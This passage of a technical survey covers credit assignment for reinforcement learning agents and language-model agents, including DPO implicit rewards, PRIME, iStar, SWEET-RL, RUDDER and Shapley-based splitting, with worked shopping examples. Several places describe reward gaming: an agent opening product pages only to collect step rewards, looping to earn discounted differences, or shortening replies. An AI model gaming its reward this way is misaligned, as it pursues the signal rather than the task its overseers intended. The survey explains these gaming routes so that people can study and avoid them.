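Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and samples of 64 steps. A program added up the true step rewards and showed the agent only the total at the end of each episode. Over 30 runs per task, the method generally learned faster and ended with better policies than alternatives including uniform redistribution and RUDDER (covered in the next section). Removing the penalty made results worse on most tasks. Samples larger than 64 helped noticeably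 only on HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early.

These tests suited the method because no person judged any episode and every score was a sum of step rewards by construction. Running is also repetitive, so spreading credit evenly is a reasonable guess. That guess is poor in the shopping example. Suppose episode A has a score of 2, and the model samples two of its four steps. The penalty is 4 if buying the right coat gets the whole reward of 2, but only 1.33 if each of the two inspections gets 1. Both assignments fit the score perfectly, so the penalty favors rewarding the inspections.

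### What the data leave open

Ren and colleagues call return decomposition "ill-posed", because there are far fewer scores than steps. The table shows two of the reward functions that the first section suggested for the shopping example:

| Step rewards | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that a rater prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for each inspection, 0 otherwise | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| +2 for buying the right coat, 0 otherwise | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |

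Comparing A with B can't separate the two, and neither can knowing their exact scores. There are four unknown rewards, for searching, inspecting, buying the right coat and buying the wrong one, but the two scores give only two equations. A comparison gives even less information because it depends only on the difference between the scores, and the reward for the search cancels out.

One rater's comparison of A with the episode from the first section that had twelve inspections and no purchase is nearly enough to choose between the two reward functions. That episode scores 12 under the first function and 0 under the second. The first therefore predicts that a rater will almost never prefer A, while the second predicts that a rater will prefer A 88% of the time.

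But the data have to contain such an episode. If the agent that produced the data always inspects two coats before buying the right one, and never inspects any before buying the wrong one, fitting the model can't separate the value of inspecting from the value of buying the right coat. More episodes of the same kind wouldn't help. This is a good reason to keep collecting comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. Once the agent starts opening product pages just to earn reward, raters see the resulting episodes and can mark them down.

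Other ambiguities remain no matter what data is collected. For example, every shopping episode here starts with a search, followed by at least one more step. Adding 1 to the reward for the search and subtracting 1 from the reward for the second step, whatever it is, leaves every episode's total unchanged, so neither scores nor comparisons can reveal the change. This is harmless because the ranking of the agent's policies stays the same.

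So the model's step rewards have to add up to the right episode totals, including for behaviour the agent hasn't tried yet, but they don't have to match the true step rewards.

### How much data longer episodes need

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, calculated how many episodes this takes. In their setting, one policy has collected *n* episodes of *H* steps, each with a total score between 0 and 1. A learner picks, from |𝓡| candidate reward functions, the one that minimises the squared error on the totals. *J*(π) is the true expected return of some other policy π, and *J*<sub>r̂</sub>(π) is its expected return under the fitted rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ:

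$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor." *C*(π) measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the new policy visits the pair to how often the old policy did.

If the number of steps doubles, *H*<sup>3/2</sup> becomes 2.83 times as large. To keep the same bound, √*n* has to grow by the same factor, so *n* has to grow by a factor of 2.83², or 8. If episodes are ten times as long, *n* has to be a thousand times as large. These figures assume the other terms stay fixed, but longer tasks usually have more states to cover and need a richer set of candidates. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, though, so an actual task may need much less data.

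Eightfold growth is much better than researchers had reason to expect. The obvious way to transfer a fit from one policy to another is to compare how often the two produce each complete episode, but that ratio can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose that at each of 50 steps the old policy picks the better of two actions half the time and the new one picks it 90% of the time, and that the actions don't affect which states come later. The largest ratio for any single step is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the bound depends on this ratio. For the complete episode in which every action is the better one, the ratio is 1.8<sup>50</sup>, or about 6 trillion.

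A model can predict the episode scores correctly even when its step rewards are wrong, because errors can cancel. If it overestimates one step by 5 and underestimates another by 5, the total is right, but a new policy might take the first step without the second. Jia and colleagues prove that shared states limit this problem. When many recorded episodes reach the same state by different routes, what happens afterward doesn't depend on the route, so the data contain many combinations of beginnings and endings. If the model overestimated some beginnings and underestimated others, the errors couldn't cancel in every combination, and the model would fit the episode scores poorly. The error accumulated on the way to a well-visited state must therefore be about the same for every route, so it is harmless, like the loan above.

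The theorem assumes that the score is a sum of step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the data cover the new policy. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. An agent that opens product pages forever reaches states that the recorded agent never reached, so *C*(π) is infinite for its policy and the theorem gives no guarantee. Because the learner may end up with any policy, the data must cover every policy. Jia and colleagues also describe a more cautious version that assumes the worst wherever data are thin, and this version only needs data that cover the best policy.

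Language-model agents pose a further problem because their state is usually the whole text so far. Two different episodes almost never share a state after the first few turns, so their routes don't meet and the argument about combinations fails. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when the state contains the full history, coverage of states and actions essentially becomes coverage of complete episodes, which brings back ratios in the trillions.

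For comparisons instead of scores, the bound keeps the same form but limits the error in the difference between two policies' returns. It gains a factor of *V*e<sup>2*V*</sup>, where *V* is the largest possible episode score. Doubling the horizon still takes eight times as many comparisons if *V* stays fixed, but raising *V* from 2 to 4 takes about 12,000 times as many. The increase is this large because raters almost always choose an episode that is far better than the other, so their answers no longer show how much better it is. Jia and colleagues consider this a basic property of the Bradley–Terry model. If each step can add a fixed amount to the score, *V* grows with the length of the episode, and the number of comparisons the guarantee requires grows exponentially with that length.

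These results are about learning from a fixed set of episodes. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied agents that collect their own data, and their results are more mixed. They found an algorithm that also needs a number of episodes proportional to *H*³, and a version for comparisons that is about as efficient. But the algorithm has to fit the rewards and the values together. Fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because the agent may keep following a mistaken reward model to places where the data never correct the mistake. They also showed that totals can be a much worse signal than step rewards even in very short episodes. In some two-step problems with *d* parameters in the reward, an agent that sees step rewards needs a number of episodes roughly proportional to *d*², while one that sees only totals needs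 exponentially many in *d*.

### Reading step rewards off two policies

A language model can serve as the reward model without a new output layer. This idea comes from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to train chatbots on comparisons without a separate reward model.

DPO starts from a policy that maximises the episode score minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, π<sub>ref</sub>. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. If every action has only one possible result, the best policy is:

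$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

It makes each episode more likely the higher its score. *Z* is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is the same for all attempts at one task. Solving for the score gives *R*(τ) = β log(π\*(τ)/π<sub>ref</sub>(τ)) + β log *Z*. The probability of a series of actions is the product of their individual probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over steps:

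$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \beta \log Z$$

This is a return decomposition. When the Bradley–Terry model compares two attempts at the same task, *Z* cancels, and what remains is the comparison loss from the start of this section with a particular kind of step reward:

$$r_\phi(s_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

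Training adjusts the network π<sub>φ</sub> until the sums of these *implicit step rewards* fit the comparisons. An action gets a positive reward if π<sub>φ</sub> makes it more likely than the reference policy does. In the shopping example, suppose the reference policy is equally likely to inspect or buy after the search, and training on A and B shifts π<sub>φ</sub> to 80% for inspecting and 20% for buying. With β = 0.05, the reward is 0.05 × log(0.8/0.5) = +0.024 for inspecting and −0.046 for buying at once. The search appears in both episodes, so its reward cancels in the loss.

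The form also rules out some bad solutions. Since probabilities add up to 1, the actions available in a state can't all have positive rewards, and their average reward under the reference policy is never above zero. Every step therefore can't have a reward of 1, even though that would explain the comparison of A and B as well as any other solution, but inspecting can still have a positive reward.

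*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows that the same log ratio yields step rewards whichever loss is used to fit it to the results, so the comparison loss is only one option. On mathematics problems, its model beat a strong baseline that obtained step labels by search, while using less than 1/38 of the baseline's training data. Adding step labels did not improve the model further. For agents, *AgentRM* (2025) fits the log ratios to a progress score from the environment by minimizing squared error.

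### PRIME: a reward for every token

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used implicit rewards to train a policy on mathematics and programming problems. Their method, PRIME, computes each token's reward from a log ratio. The policy answers each problem four times, and a program checks the final answer or counts the tests that the code passes. PRIME then updates the reward model so that the sum of an answer's token rewards, put through the logistic function, predicts whether the answer was right. It trains the policy on both the token rewards and the result of the check.

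After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks, against 36.9% for training on the outcome alone. It also reached the same training reward 2.5 times faster. Cui and colleagues found that updating the reward model throughout training was essential, which takes little extra work because the success checks are already available. However, these are one-turn problems, and programs produced all the labels.

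Later papers are more critical of token-level rewards. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that spreading one result over so many tokens gives a noisy signal that often generalises poorly. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reviews earlier findings that implicit rewards may also generalise worse to new kinds of data than a reward model with its own output layer, possibly because they depend more on superficial features of the wording.

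### iStar: a reward for every turn

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, applied the idea to agents that act over many turns. Their method, iStar, gives one reward for each turn, including both the reasoning and the action. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and a success check or a scoring model sorts them into good and bad.
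2. A second language model, π<sub>φ</sub>, trains on pairs of one good and one bad attempt. The reference policy is the agent's latest version, π<sub>old</sub>, and not the model from before training as in ordinary DPO.
3. The log ratio between the two gives each turn its implicit reward.
4. The agent updates on a combination of two advantages.

The loss in the second step, with β = 0.05 in the experiments, is:

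$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathrm{logistic}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^-)}\right)\right]$$

The combined advantage of turn *t* in attempt *i* is:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{i,t} = \underbrace{\frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}}_{\text{whole episode}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\frac{r_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}}_{\text{single step}}$$

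The first part is the GRPO advantage. The second compares the turn's implicit reward with those of all turns in the group, and Liu and colleagues set its weight α to 1. The table applies the formula to the shopping example, using invented implicit rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02:

| Step | Implicit reward | Episode advantage | Step advantage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
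| A: search | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| A: first inspection | +0.02 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| A: second inspection | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| A: buy the right coat | +0.02 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| B: search | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B: buy the wrong coat | −0.04 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The search still gets +1 in one episode and −1 in the other, as in plain GRPO, but the wrong purchase now stands out. The step advantage uses only the turn's own implicit reward, so a turn gets no extra credit for leading to a long series of rewarded turns. Leaving out later rewards makes sense if the implicit reward is already an advantage, as Knox and colleagues argued for chatbot training.

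Liu and colleagues tested iStar in three environments. In WebShop, the agent searches a catalogue of over a million products and has to buy one that fits a written request. In VisualSokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets on a 6 × 6 grid, where a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Programs judged success in these two environments. The table gives average success rates over three runs for models with 7 billion parameters. RLOO, which is closely related to GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of the others. GiGPO, which the section on language-model agents covers, compares actions taken in the same state.

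| Method | Smallest unit that gets its own credit | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| RLOO | Episode | 77.4% ± 1.1 | 86.3% ± 0.6 |
| GRPO | Episode | 80.1% ± 1.7 | 85.6% ± 2.8 |
| PRIME | Token | 81.5% ± 1.8 | – |
| GiGPO | Turn | 84.1% ± 3.9 | 85.9% ± 2.6 |
| iStar with RLOO | Turn | 86.5% ± 2.8 | 91.7% ± 1.2 |

The improvement over RLOO is clear in both environments, but the lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the variation between runs. All the figures are somewhat high because Liu and colleagues report each method's best validation score.

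The third environment, SOTOPIA, has two language models act out a social situation such as a negotiation. These situations have no definite right answer, so GPT-4o rates how well the agent achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. For training, a score above 6 counted as good. In the hard scenarios, iStar raised a Llama model's score from 7.92 with GRPO to 8.06 when the model talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, though Liu and colleagues report them as 14% and 48%. People didn't rank the episodes in any of the three environments, so iStar's step rewards haven't been tested with inconsistent human raters.

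In single runs on WebShop, success was 76.6% with outcomes only, 82.0% with implicit rewards for tokens and 89.1% with implicit rewards for turns. Adding the step rewards to the episode score before calculating a single advantage gave 81.3%, which suggests that it helps to keep the two signals separate. In VisualSokoban, also with single runs, the learned step rewards gave 93.0%, against 87.5% for the game's own step rewards, which include a point for each box pushed onto a target. Episodes became shorter during training, so there is no sign that the agent was adding turns to collect step rewards.

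### SWEET-RL: a critic that knows the answer

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2025) also trains a model on pairs of whole episodes and uses it to score each turn, but this model sees a reference solution that is hidden from the agent. In the paper's benchmark, ColBench, an agent writes a short Python function or a web page for a collaborator who has left out important details. The agent has up to ten rounds to ask questions or show drafts. The collaborator is another language model that can see the reference solution. The function is scored by hidden tests, and the page by how similar it looks to the reference.

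During training, the critic sees the reference solution too. This makes its job much easier, since anyone who knows the finished function can tell whether a question asks about something that matters. The score of a turn is the average log ratio per token:

$$A_\theta(o_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}$$

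Here *o* is the conversation so far, *c* is the reference solution and *L* is the number of tokens in the turn. Once the critic is trained, the agent generates 16 replies for each turn, the critic ranks them, and the agent is trained with ordinary DPO to prefer replies from the top half to replies from the bottom half. This step needs no new conversations.

On the programming task, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 40.4% of problems after this training, compared with 34.4% for DPO on whole episodes and 22.4% before training. On the web page task, its page beat GPT-4o's 48.2% of the time, compared with 42.8% for DPO on whole episodes, though the critic for this task used an ordinary output layer instead of log ratios. The unit tests and the image comparison determined which episode in each pair was better.

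Most of the benefit seems to come from the reference solution. Without it, success on the programming task fell to 31.2%, lower than DPO achieved with no step scores. Dividing credit among turns was therefore not enough to help here, and the critic needed information that the comparisons didn't contain. SWEET-RL also did worse than DPO on whole episodes when trained on 3,000 episodes, and did better only with more.

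Dividing by the length of the turn was even more important. Without this step, the agent's replies kept getting shorter and success fell to 3.6%, probably because log ratios are negative on average for text that the reference policy would write. Each extra token therefore tends to lower the total, so shorter replies tend to score higher.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a critic with an ordinary output layer on the programming task, and it did worse, at 36.2%. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that implicit rewards generalise worse, but both could be true because that finding concerns data of a different kind from the training data, while ColBench's test problems came from the same process as its training problems.

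### When the environment is random

The derivation of DPO assumes that every action has only one possible result, and so do Jia and colleagues when they extend their theorem to DPO. Agents often act in less predictable settings, where a website may be down or a customer may change their mind.

With random results, the best policy under the same kind of penalty satisfies a slightly different equation at each step, in which *V* is the value of a state after subtracting the expected penalties:

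$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\right] - V(s_t)$$

Adding this up over an episode gives:

$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = R(\tau) - V(s_1) - \underbrace{\sum_t \Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\right]\Big)}_{\text{luck}}$$

Each term in the last sum is how much better or worse the state the agent reached was than what it could have expected. Without randomness, these terms are zero, and the log ratios add up to the score minus a constant, as before. With randomness, the log ratios add up to the score minus luck, which would make them excellent step rewards, since an agent shouldn't get credit for luck. The problem is that the DPO loss fits the sum of log ratios as if it were the full score, while scores from a rater or a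 success check reflect what actually happened, including luck.

The mistake can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose the shopping agent can buy a coat from the shop itself, which gives an episode score of 0, or from an unknown seller. The unknown seller sends a nicer coat 60% of the time, which scores 2, and keeps the money without sending anything 40% of the time, which scores −10. Buying from the unknown seller therefore scores −2.8 on average. But if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer the episode with the unknown seller 53% of the time, because it usually turns out slightly better and a comparison doesn't record how bad the bad cases are. DPO therefore gives the unknown seller the higher reward, and more comparisons make this result more certain. A separate reward model avoids the mistake if its input includes what arrived. It can learn a reward of 2 for the nicer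 coat and −10 for the lost money, and reinforcement learning then averages the two correctly.

Success checks are less vulnerable because they record only whether an episode succeeded, not how good or bad the result was. If one action succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, and a pair contains exactly one success, the better action is in the winning episode 73% of the time, so the ranking is right, at least for a single choice. In longer episodes, bad luck can still distort the rewards of later steps. If the coat is out of stock and the agent correctly reports this and stops, the episode fails the check. Reporting the problem then appears only in losing episodes, which lowers its reward even though the agent did nothing wrong.

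Liu and colleagues prove that their loss is a Bradley–Terry model with a reward for each step. This holds even in a random environment, because the environment's probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel from the ratio. But the proof doesn't show that the rewards measure what each step contributed. In VisualSokoban, every move has a single result and all attempts at a task start from the same position, so the original derivation applies. In SOTOPIA, the other speaker is a language model whose replies can vary, and iStar still improved on GRPO. The episode advantage may be part of the reason, since luck makes it noisier but doesn't bias it.

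## Redistributing an episode's score among its steps

Reward redistribution takes an episode's existing score and divides it among the steps. The score can come from a success check or from a model trained on human comparisons of whole episodes. The method doesn't have to assume that this score is a sum of step rewards.

There are two main ways to split an episode's score among its steps. One predicts the score after each step and credits the step with the change in the prediction. The other estimates how important each step was and divides the score in proportion.

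### Rewarding changes in a prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a network to predict an episode's final score after every step. The network is an LSTM, a type that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. If *p*₀ is the prediction before the first step and *p*ₜ the prediction after step *t*, the reward for step *t* is the change:

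$$r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

When these rewards are added up, every prediction in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain, which is why mathematicians call this a *telescoping sum*:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = (p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + \dots + (p_T - p_{T-1}) = p_T - p_0$$

Suppose the network predicts 0.5 at the start of shopping episode A, and then 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.95 after its four steps. The actual score is 1.

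| Step in episode A | Prediction before | Prediction after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First inspection | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Second inspection | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Buy the right coat | 0.7 | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| Correction at the end | 0.95 | 1 (actual score) | +0.05 |

The four steps earn 0.45, which is 0.95 − 0.5. RUDDER then pays a correction for the remaining prediction error, which brings the total to the actual score minus the initial prediction. (The original version also credits the initial 0.5 to the first step, so that the total is exactly 1. This makes no difference to the agent, because every attempt at the task starts from the same prediction.)

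In episode B, the search again earns 0, which it would not under GRPO. Buying the wrong coat might lower the prediction from 0.5 to 0.05, so that step would earn −0.45.

These rewards are close to advantages. With the exact figures from the first section, the prediction would have risen to 0.8 after the first inspection, giving a reward of 0.3, equal to the advantage of inspecting. The change in an exact prediction is the action's advantage plus any luck in how the environment responded, which averages out to zero. The agent can then judge an action by that action's average reward, without waiting to see what follows.

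Because predictions are inexact, a network that evaluates each state separately might predict 0.70, 0.72 and 0.69 on three equally promising pages. The agent would then get small rewards and penalties even though its prospects had not changed. An LSTM is less prone to this because its prediction mostly stays the same until it stores new information.

Late states can also reveal the result. If the basket contains the right coat, the network can predict success from the basket alone and never learn which earlier step mattered. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they give the network only the differences between successive steps, so it has to store an important change when it happens.

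### How RUDDER performed

In 2018, Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small artificial tasks with delayed rewards. In one, the agent had to defuse a bomb but was rewarded for success only at the end, while running away brought small immediate rewards. RUDDER learned faster than the standard methods on all three tasks, and its lead grew as the delay increased.

Results on 52 Atari games were less clear. Compared with the same algorithm without redistribution, RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and reached a higher final score on 29. The gains were largest in games with long delays before rewards, such as Bowling, where RUDDER credited the actions that steered the ball. The researchers warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards come promptly, and that the LSTM struggles with very long sequences. All the scores came from the games and simulations, not from people.

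Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, compared RUDDER with a newer method on a task based on an example from the RUDDER paper. The agent decides whether to repair a watch, and finds out 50 steps later whether the repair made money. Selvakumar's method uses statistical tests to find which parts of the state respond to the agent's actions. At the points where they respond, it records the average profit that followed each choice. Over 20 runs, it needed an average of 1,532 episodes to make the right decision 95% of the time, while RUDDER needed 3,327.

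The task suits this method well because the state is just five numbers and only one decision matters. The statistical test doesn't work on the text that a language-model agent reads. For AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps, Selvakumar instead gave more weight to turns that changed something in the environment. The success rate was 46%, compared with 35% when every turn got equal credit, but each method was run only once, and the comparison didn't include RUDDER.

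### When the best policy stays the same

Redistribution is closely related to *potential-based shaping*, an older way of adding rewards to speed up learning. It uses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. When the agent takes action *a* and moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an extra reward, where γ is the discount factor:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

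Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it. The discounted sum of the extra rewards telescopes too:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 in every final state, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The agent's actions can't change the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

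*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies this to conversations with verifiable outcomes. It uses no discounting and sets the potential to 0 at the start and the end, so the final turn receives the outcome reward minus the credit already given. If the shopping agent receives 0.2 for inspecting a coat and then gives up, its last step receives −0.2, and its total is 0, as for any other failure.

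RUDDER replaces the final reward instead of adding to it, but the reasoning is similar. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that without discounting, the best policies stay the same if each episode's total reward still equals its score. Adding an amount that depends only on the starting state, or multiplying every total by the same positive number, doesn't change the best policies either. The result holds however the score is split among the steps, even if the split uses information from the end of the episode.

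The guarantee fails if any of these conditions does:

- **The final correction is missing.** The agent then maximises the prediction of success, so a failure that looks convincing to the network pays as well as a success.
- **The agent discounts, but the step rewards are plain differences.** Suppose γ is 0.99 and putting a coat in the basket raises the prediction by 0.2, while taking it out lowers it by 0.2. Doing one and then the other earns 0.2 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.002, so the agent profits from going round in circles. The γ in the shaping formula removes this profit.
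- **The shares no longer add up.** Normalising step rewards separately within each episode can change how the episodes' totals compare.

The theorems apply to an agent that maximises the total reward. If the agent is trained to maximise only each action's immediate reward, a split that credits the wrong step can favour the wrong action, even when the total is right. The theorems also don't guarantee that training will find the best policy.

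Rewarding each step by the change in the predicted score limits what the agent can gain from intermediate steps. If predictions stay between 0 and 1 and start at 0.5, opening product pages can earn at most 0.5 in total, however many pages the agent opens. With a fixed reward per page, the total would grow with every page opened.

### Importance weights from a world model

*Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) uses importance weights to choose among the many step rewards that fit the same comparisons. Its method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a reward model on pairs of segments, much as Christiano and colleagues did, and a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. The world model is a transformer, so it computes *attention* weights that set how much each earlier state or action contributes to its prediction.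 The average attention on a step becomes its importance α.

A second term in the training loss then pulls each step's reward towards its share of the segment's predicted return, Ĝ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{comparison}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat r_t - \alpha_t\,\hat G\right)^2$$

If Ĝ is 2 and a step has 40% of the attention, its target is 0.8. The idea is that the steps which best predict what comes next also summarise the episode, and that people attend to those steps when they judge it.

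A program with the true reward supplied all the comparisons. Relative to an agent trained on the true reward, Hindsight PRIOR had an average success rate of 0.66 on six robot-arm tasks, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE, the method it extends. On three movement tasks, their average rewards, measured the same way, were 0.59 and 0.48. Giving every step an equal share did about as well as PEBBLE, so the benefit seems to come from the weights. But the weights can't replace the comparisons, since the agent learned nothing when Verma and Metcalf made λ so large that the comparisons hardly counted.

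### Learning the weights from comparisons

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, learn the weights and the rewards together. They replace the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted one:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\sum_t w^1_t\,\hat r^1_t - \sum_t w^0_t\,\hat r^0_t\right)$$

Each reward depends on everything in the segment up to that step, and each weight depends on the whole segment. One dramatic moment can therefore decide a comparison, as it may for a human rater.

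The researchers provided the human labels themselves, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task. The table shows averages over eight runs. The first two rows are scores relative to an expert, and the last is a success rate in per cent.

| Tasks | True reward | Plain sum, reward from current step | Plain sum, reward from history | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
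| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

In the maze segments that Kim and colleagues show, the weights peak when the robot turns towards the goal or flips over. But the agent is trained on r̂ alone, without the weights, so two steps with the same r̂ get the same reward even if one had fifty times the weight in the rater's choice. The agent therefore maximises a different score from the one that explained the comparisons, and the guarantee from the previous section doesn't apply. The improvement may come as much from a better model of the rewards as from dividing credit among the steps.

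On some tasks, the simpler models did much better with labels from a program than with labels from people. The program often disagreed with the human raters, partly because it ignored things like which way the robot was facing. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with program-generated labels can be misleading, which is a reason for caution about the results for Hindsight PRIOR.

### Weights from a demonstration

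Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take the weights from an expert demonstration. For each step in a segment, the method finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance *d* between them. Similar steps get more weight:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k/\tau}}$$

A small τ concentrates the weight on the closest matches, and a very large τ makes all the weights equal. The weighted rewards then go into the Bradley–Terry model, as in Preference Transformer.

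With one demonstration and 200 comparisons per task, the average success rate on eight robot-arm tasks was 69%. An ordinary reward model reached 42% and Preference Transformer 39%, although neither had the demonstration. The best of the methods that combined both kinds of data reached 45%. The labels in these tests apparently came from a program. In a separate test, experienced human annotators made 200 comparisons for each of two tasks:

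| Task | Preference Transformer | Demonstration weights |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | 19% | 56% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 39% | 70% |

Gao and colleagues also used their weights in the extra loss term from Hindsight PRIOR. This did worse than the weighted sum on the three tasks they tried (37% against 75% on a sweeping task). They suspect the extra term conflicts with the comparisons.

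However, similarity to an expert is a poor guide to mistakes. Suppose the expert's demonstration includes the same search as episode B but nothing like the wrong purchase, so the search has a distance of 0 and the purchase a distance of 2. With τ = 0.7, the value that worked best, the search gets 95% of the weight and the purchase only 5%, even though the rater disliked the episode because of the purchase.

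### Splitting a language reward model's score

A chatbot's reward model gives one score to a finished reply, and the simplest way to split that score among the tokens follows RUDDER. *RED* (2024) runs the existing reward model on the reply up to each token and rewards that token with the change in score from the previous one. The reward model needs no further training, but because it learned from complete replies, it may score partial ones unreliably.

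*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among tokens in proportion to the attention each one gets in the reward model's last layer when the model produces the score. This adds almost no computation because the reward model has already calculated the attention weights.

Chan and colleagues write these rewards as changes in a potential to prove that the best policy stays the same. But their potential depends on the finished reply's score, which a half-written reply doesn't determine if the model chooses its words at random. The potential also ends at the full score, not at 0. The conclusion still holds because each reply's total reward is its original score or a fixed multiple of it.

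Attention weights are never negative, so every token gets a reward with the same sign as the total. A bad phrase in a good reply earns a positive reward. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, avoid this with *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. Each member gets the average amount they add to the payoff, taken over every order in which the team could assemble:

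$$\mathrm{share}_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

*N* is the number of members, *v*(*S*) is the payoff of a smaller team *S*, and the sum runs over all teams without member *i*. Suppose the payoff is the success rate, which is 0.8 for inspecting and then buying, 0.2 for buying alone, and 0 for inspecting alone. Inspecting adds 0 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.3. Buying adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, so its share is 0.5. The shares add up to 0.8, the payoff of the full team.

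In SCAR, the team members are tokens, phrases or sentences, and *v* is the reward model's score for the reply with only the selected parts kept and the rest left blank. Twenty phrases have over a million possible combinations, so Cao and colleagues use an approximation that requires far fewer.

Both papers compare their weights with giving the whole score at the end and with dividing it equally among all tokens. The figures are reward-model scores, so they are comparable only within a row.

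| Paper | Task | Score at the end | Equal shares | Attention or Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Chan and colleagues | Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Chan and colleagues | Helpful replies | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Cao and colleagues | Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Cao and colleagues | Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
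| Cao and colleagues | Helpful replies | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

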